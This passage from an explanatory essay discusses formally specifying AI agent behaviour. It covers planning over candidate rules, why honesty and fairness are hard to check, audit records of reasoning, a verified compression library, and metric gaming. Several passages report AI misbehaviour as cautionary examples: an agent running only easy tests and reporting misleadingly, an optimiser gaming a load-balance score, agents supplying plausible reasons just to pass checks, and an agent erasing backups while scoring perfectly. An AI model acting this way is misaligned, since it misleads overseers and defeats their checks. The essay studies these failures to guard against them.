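| Minimum regret | 25 | 0 | 3 |

Considering just three formulas removed nearly all the violations, even though none of them was the true formula. Together, they apparently contained the missing rule. Caution made the robot less flexible. There are 6,720 acceptable ways to order the pieces, and in simulation the minimum-regret robot used 1,962 different orders, compared with 4,882 when the accepted risk was 0.3.

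Planning also takes more computation, since the planner has to track progress on every formula at once. The automaton for all 25 formulas had 3,025 states, compared with 193 for the most probable formula alone, and in the worst case its size grows exponentially with the number of formulas. A more basic limitation is that the probabilities cover only the candidate formulas on the list. If every candidate permits the agent to erase the backups, an agent that minimizes regret may erase them and still get a perfect score.

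### Honesty, fairness and other judgements

Some requirements are hard to state in checkable form even when the people who wrote them agree on what they mean. *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'* (nikomatsakis, 2026) gives the example of a rule that a warning must appear on every relevant form "in a prominent fashion". A developer could replace "prominent" with a minimum text size and a position near the top of the page, but pale grey text on a white background would satisfy both conditions without being prominent.

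Honesty is hard to state in checkable form. The rule "never assert what you don't believe" can be written in temporal logic as G (assert → believe), but a trace of an agent's messages doesn't contain its beliefs. Parts of the rule are checkable. For example, if an agent reports that a program passed its tests, software can look for a successful test run earlier in the trace. But an agent that ran only the easy tests could still write "all the tests I ran passed", which is true but misleading. Deciding whether a statement is misleading requires estimating what the reader will conclude from it.

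Fairness has many exact definitions, and they conflict. Suppose a lender has two groups of 100 applicants, and 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second would repay a loan. If the lender could predict this perfectly and approved exactly the people who would repay, it would be fair in the sense that it applied the same standard to everyone. But it would approve the first group twice as often, so it would fail a definition that requires equal approval rates. To equalise the rates, it would have to refuse people who would repay or lend to people who wouldn't. A computer can check either definition, but people have to decide which one is fair in this case.

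Some definitions of fairness can't be specified as a set of acceptable traces. For example, the rule that two applicants who differ only in sex must receive the same decision relates one run to another, so no single trace can show whether a lender complies. Computer scientists call such requirements *hyperproperties*. They can check some hyperproperties by comparing pairs of runs, but the methods described so far learn sets of individual traces.

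For requirements that software can't check, nikomatsakis proposes checking how an agent reached its judgement. For example, an agent decides whether a warning on a form is prominent, then records its reasons and the material it relied on. Ordinary software verifies that the record exists and that the material hasn't changed. If someone redesigns the form, the check fails and the agent has to reconsider. People can audit the record, and other agents can review the reasons later and may find mistakes that the first one missed. But the automatic check doesn't test whether the reasons are good, so an agent aiming mainly to pass could supply plausible ones.

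### Whether partial specifications help

Specifying what can be specified is easiest to justify when the checkable part is valuable by itself. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression library with a formal proof that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the library to make it faster, and the proof assistant Lean rechecked the proof after each change. On 212 MB of test files, the resulting library took 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a version written in Rust, though some other libraries were faster.

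These agents were under the same pressure for speed as the ones that wrote the database. They could not gain speed by losing data, because the proof covered every possible file, not just those in a benchmark. The specification didn't cover security or memory use, and lean-zip used more memory than the Rust version. But the proof ruled out data loss, an important kind of failure, as long as its assumptions held, so people no longer had to check each new version for it.

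An incomplete rule can also help people work out what they want. As nikomatsakis points out, seeing where an oversimplified rule fails is a good way to find a better one. Someone who sees the pale grey warning will think of adding a rule about contrast.

The case against measuring these requirements is that people and agents concentrate on what the checker measures. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser that had to balance the load among the parts of a neural network and improved its score by sending no work to some of them. If nobody had measured the balance, the optimiser would have had no reason to do this.

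People's attention may shift in the same way. If a company has formalised 40 rules about file permissions and none about misleading customers, its managers will see 40 passed checks every morning and may come to read them as a report on whether the agent is behaving well. Rules that are easy to formalise are the most likely to be on the list, but they are no more likely than others to be the most important. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, adds that companies now use AI to turn policies into instructions for agents, and that important exceptions can be lost in the process. An agent may then follow its instructions exactly while neglecting the reason for them.

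How much of this happens depends on how the company uses the specification. If the agent is rewarded for satisfying the 40 rules, training will push it towards the easiest way of satisfying them, and it will neglect any unwritten requirements that get in the way. If the rules only block forbidden actions, the agent gains nothing by satisfying them more thoroughly, although it may still look for a way around them. Neither use of the rules keeps managers attentive to the requirements that couldn't be formalised. For that, the company would need to list those requirements next to the formalised ones and have people read samples of the agent's letters to customers, even on days when every automatic check has passed.
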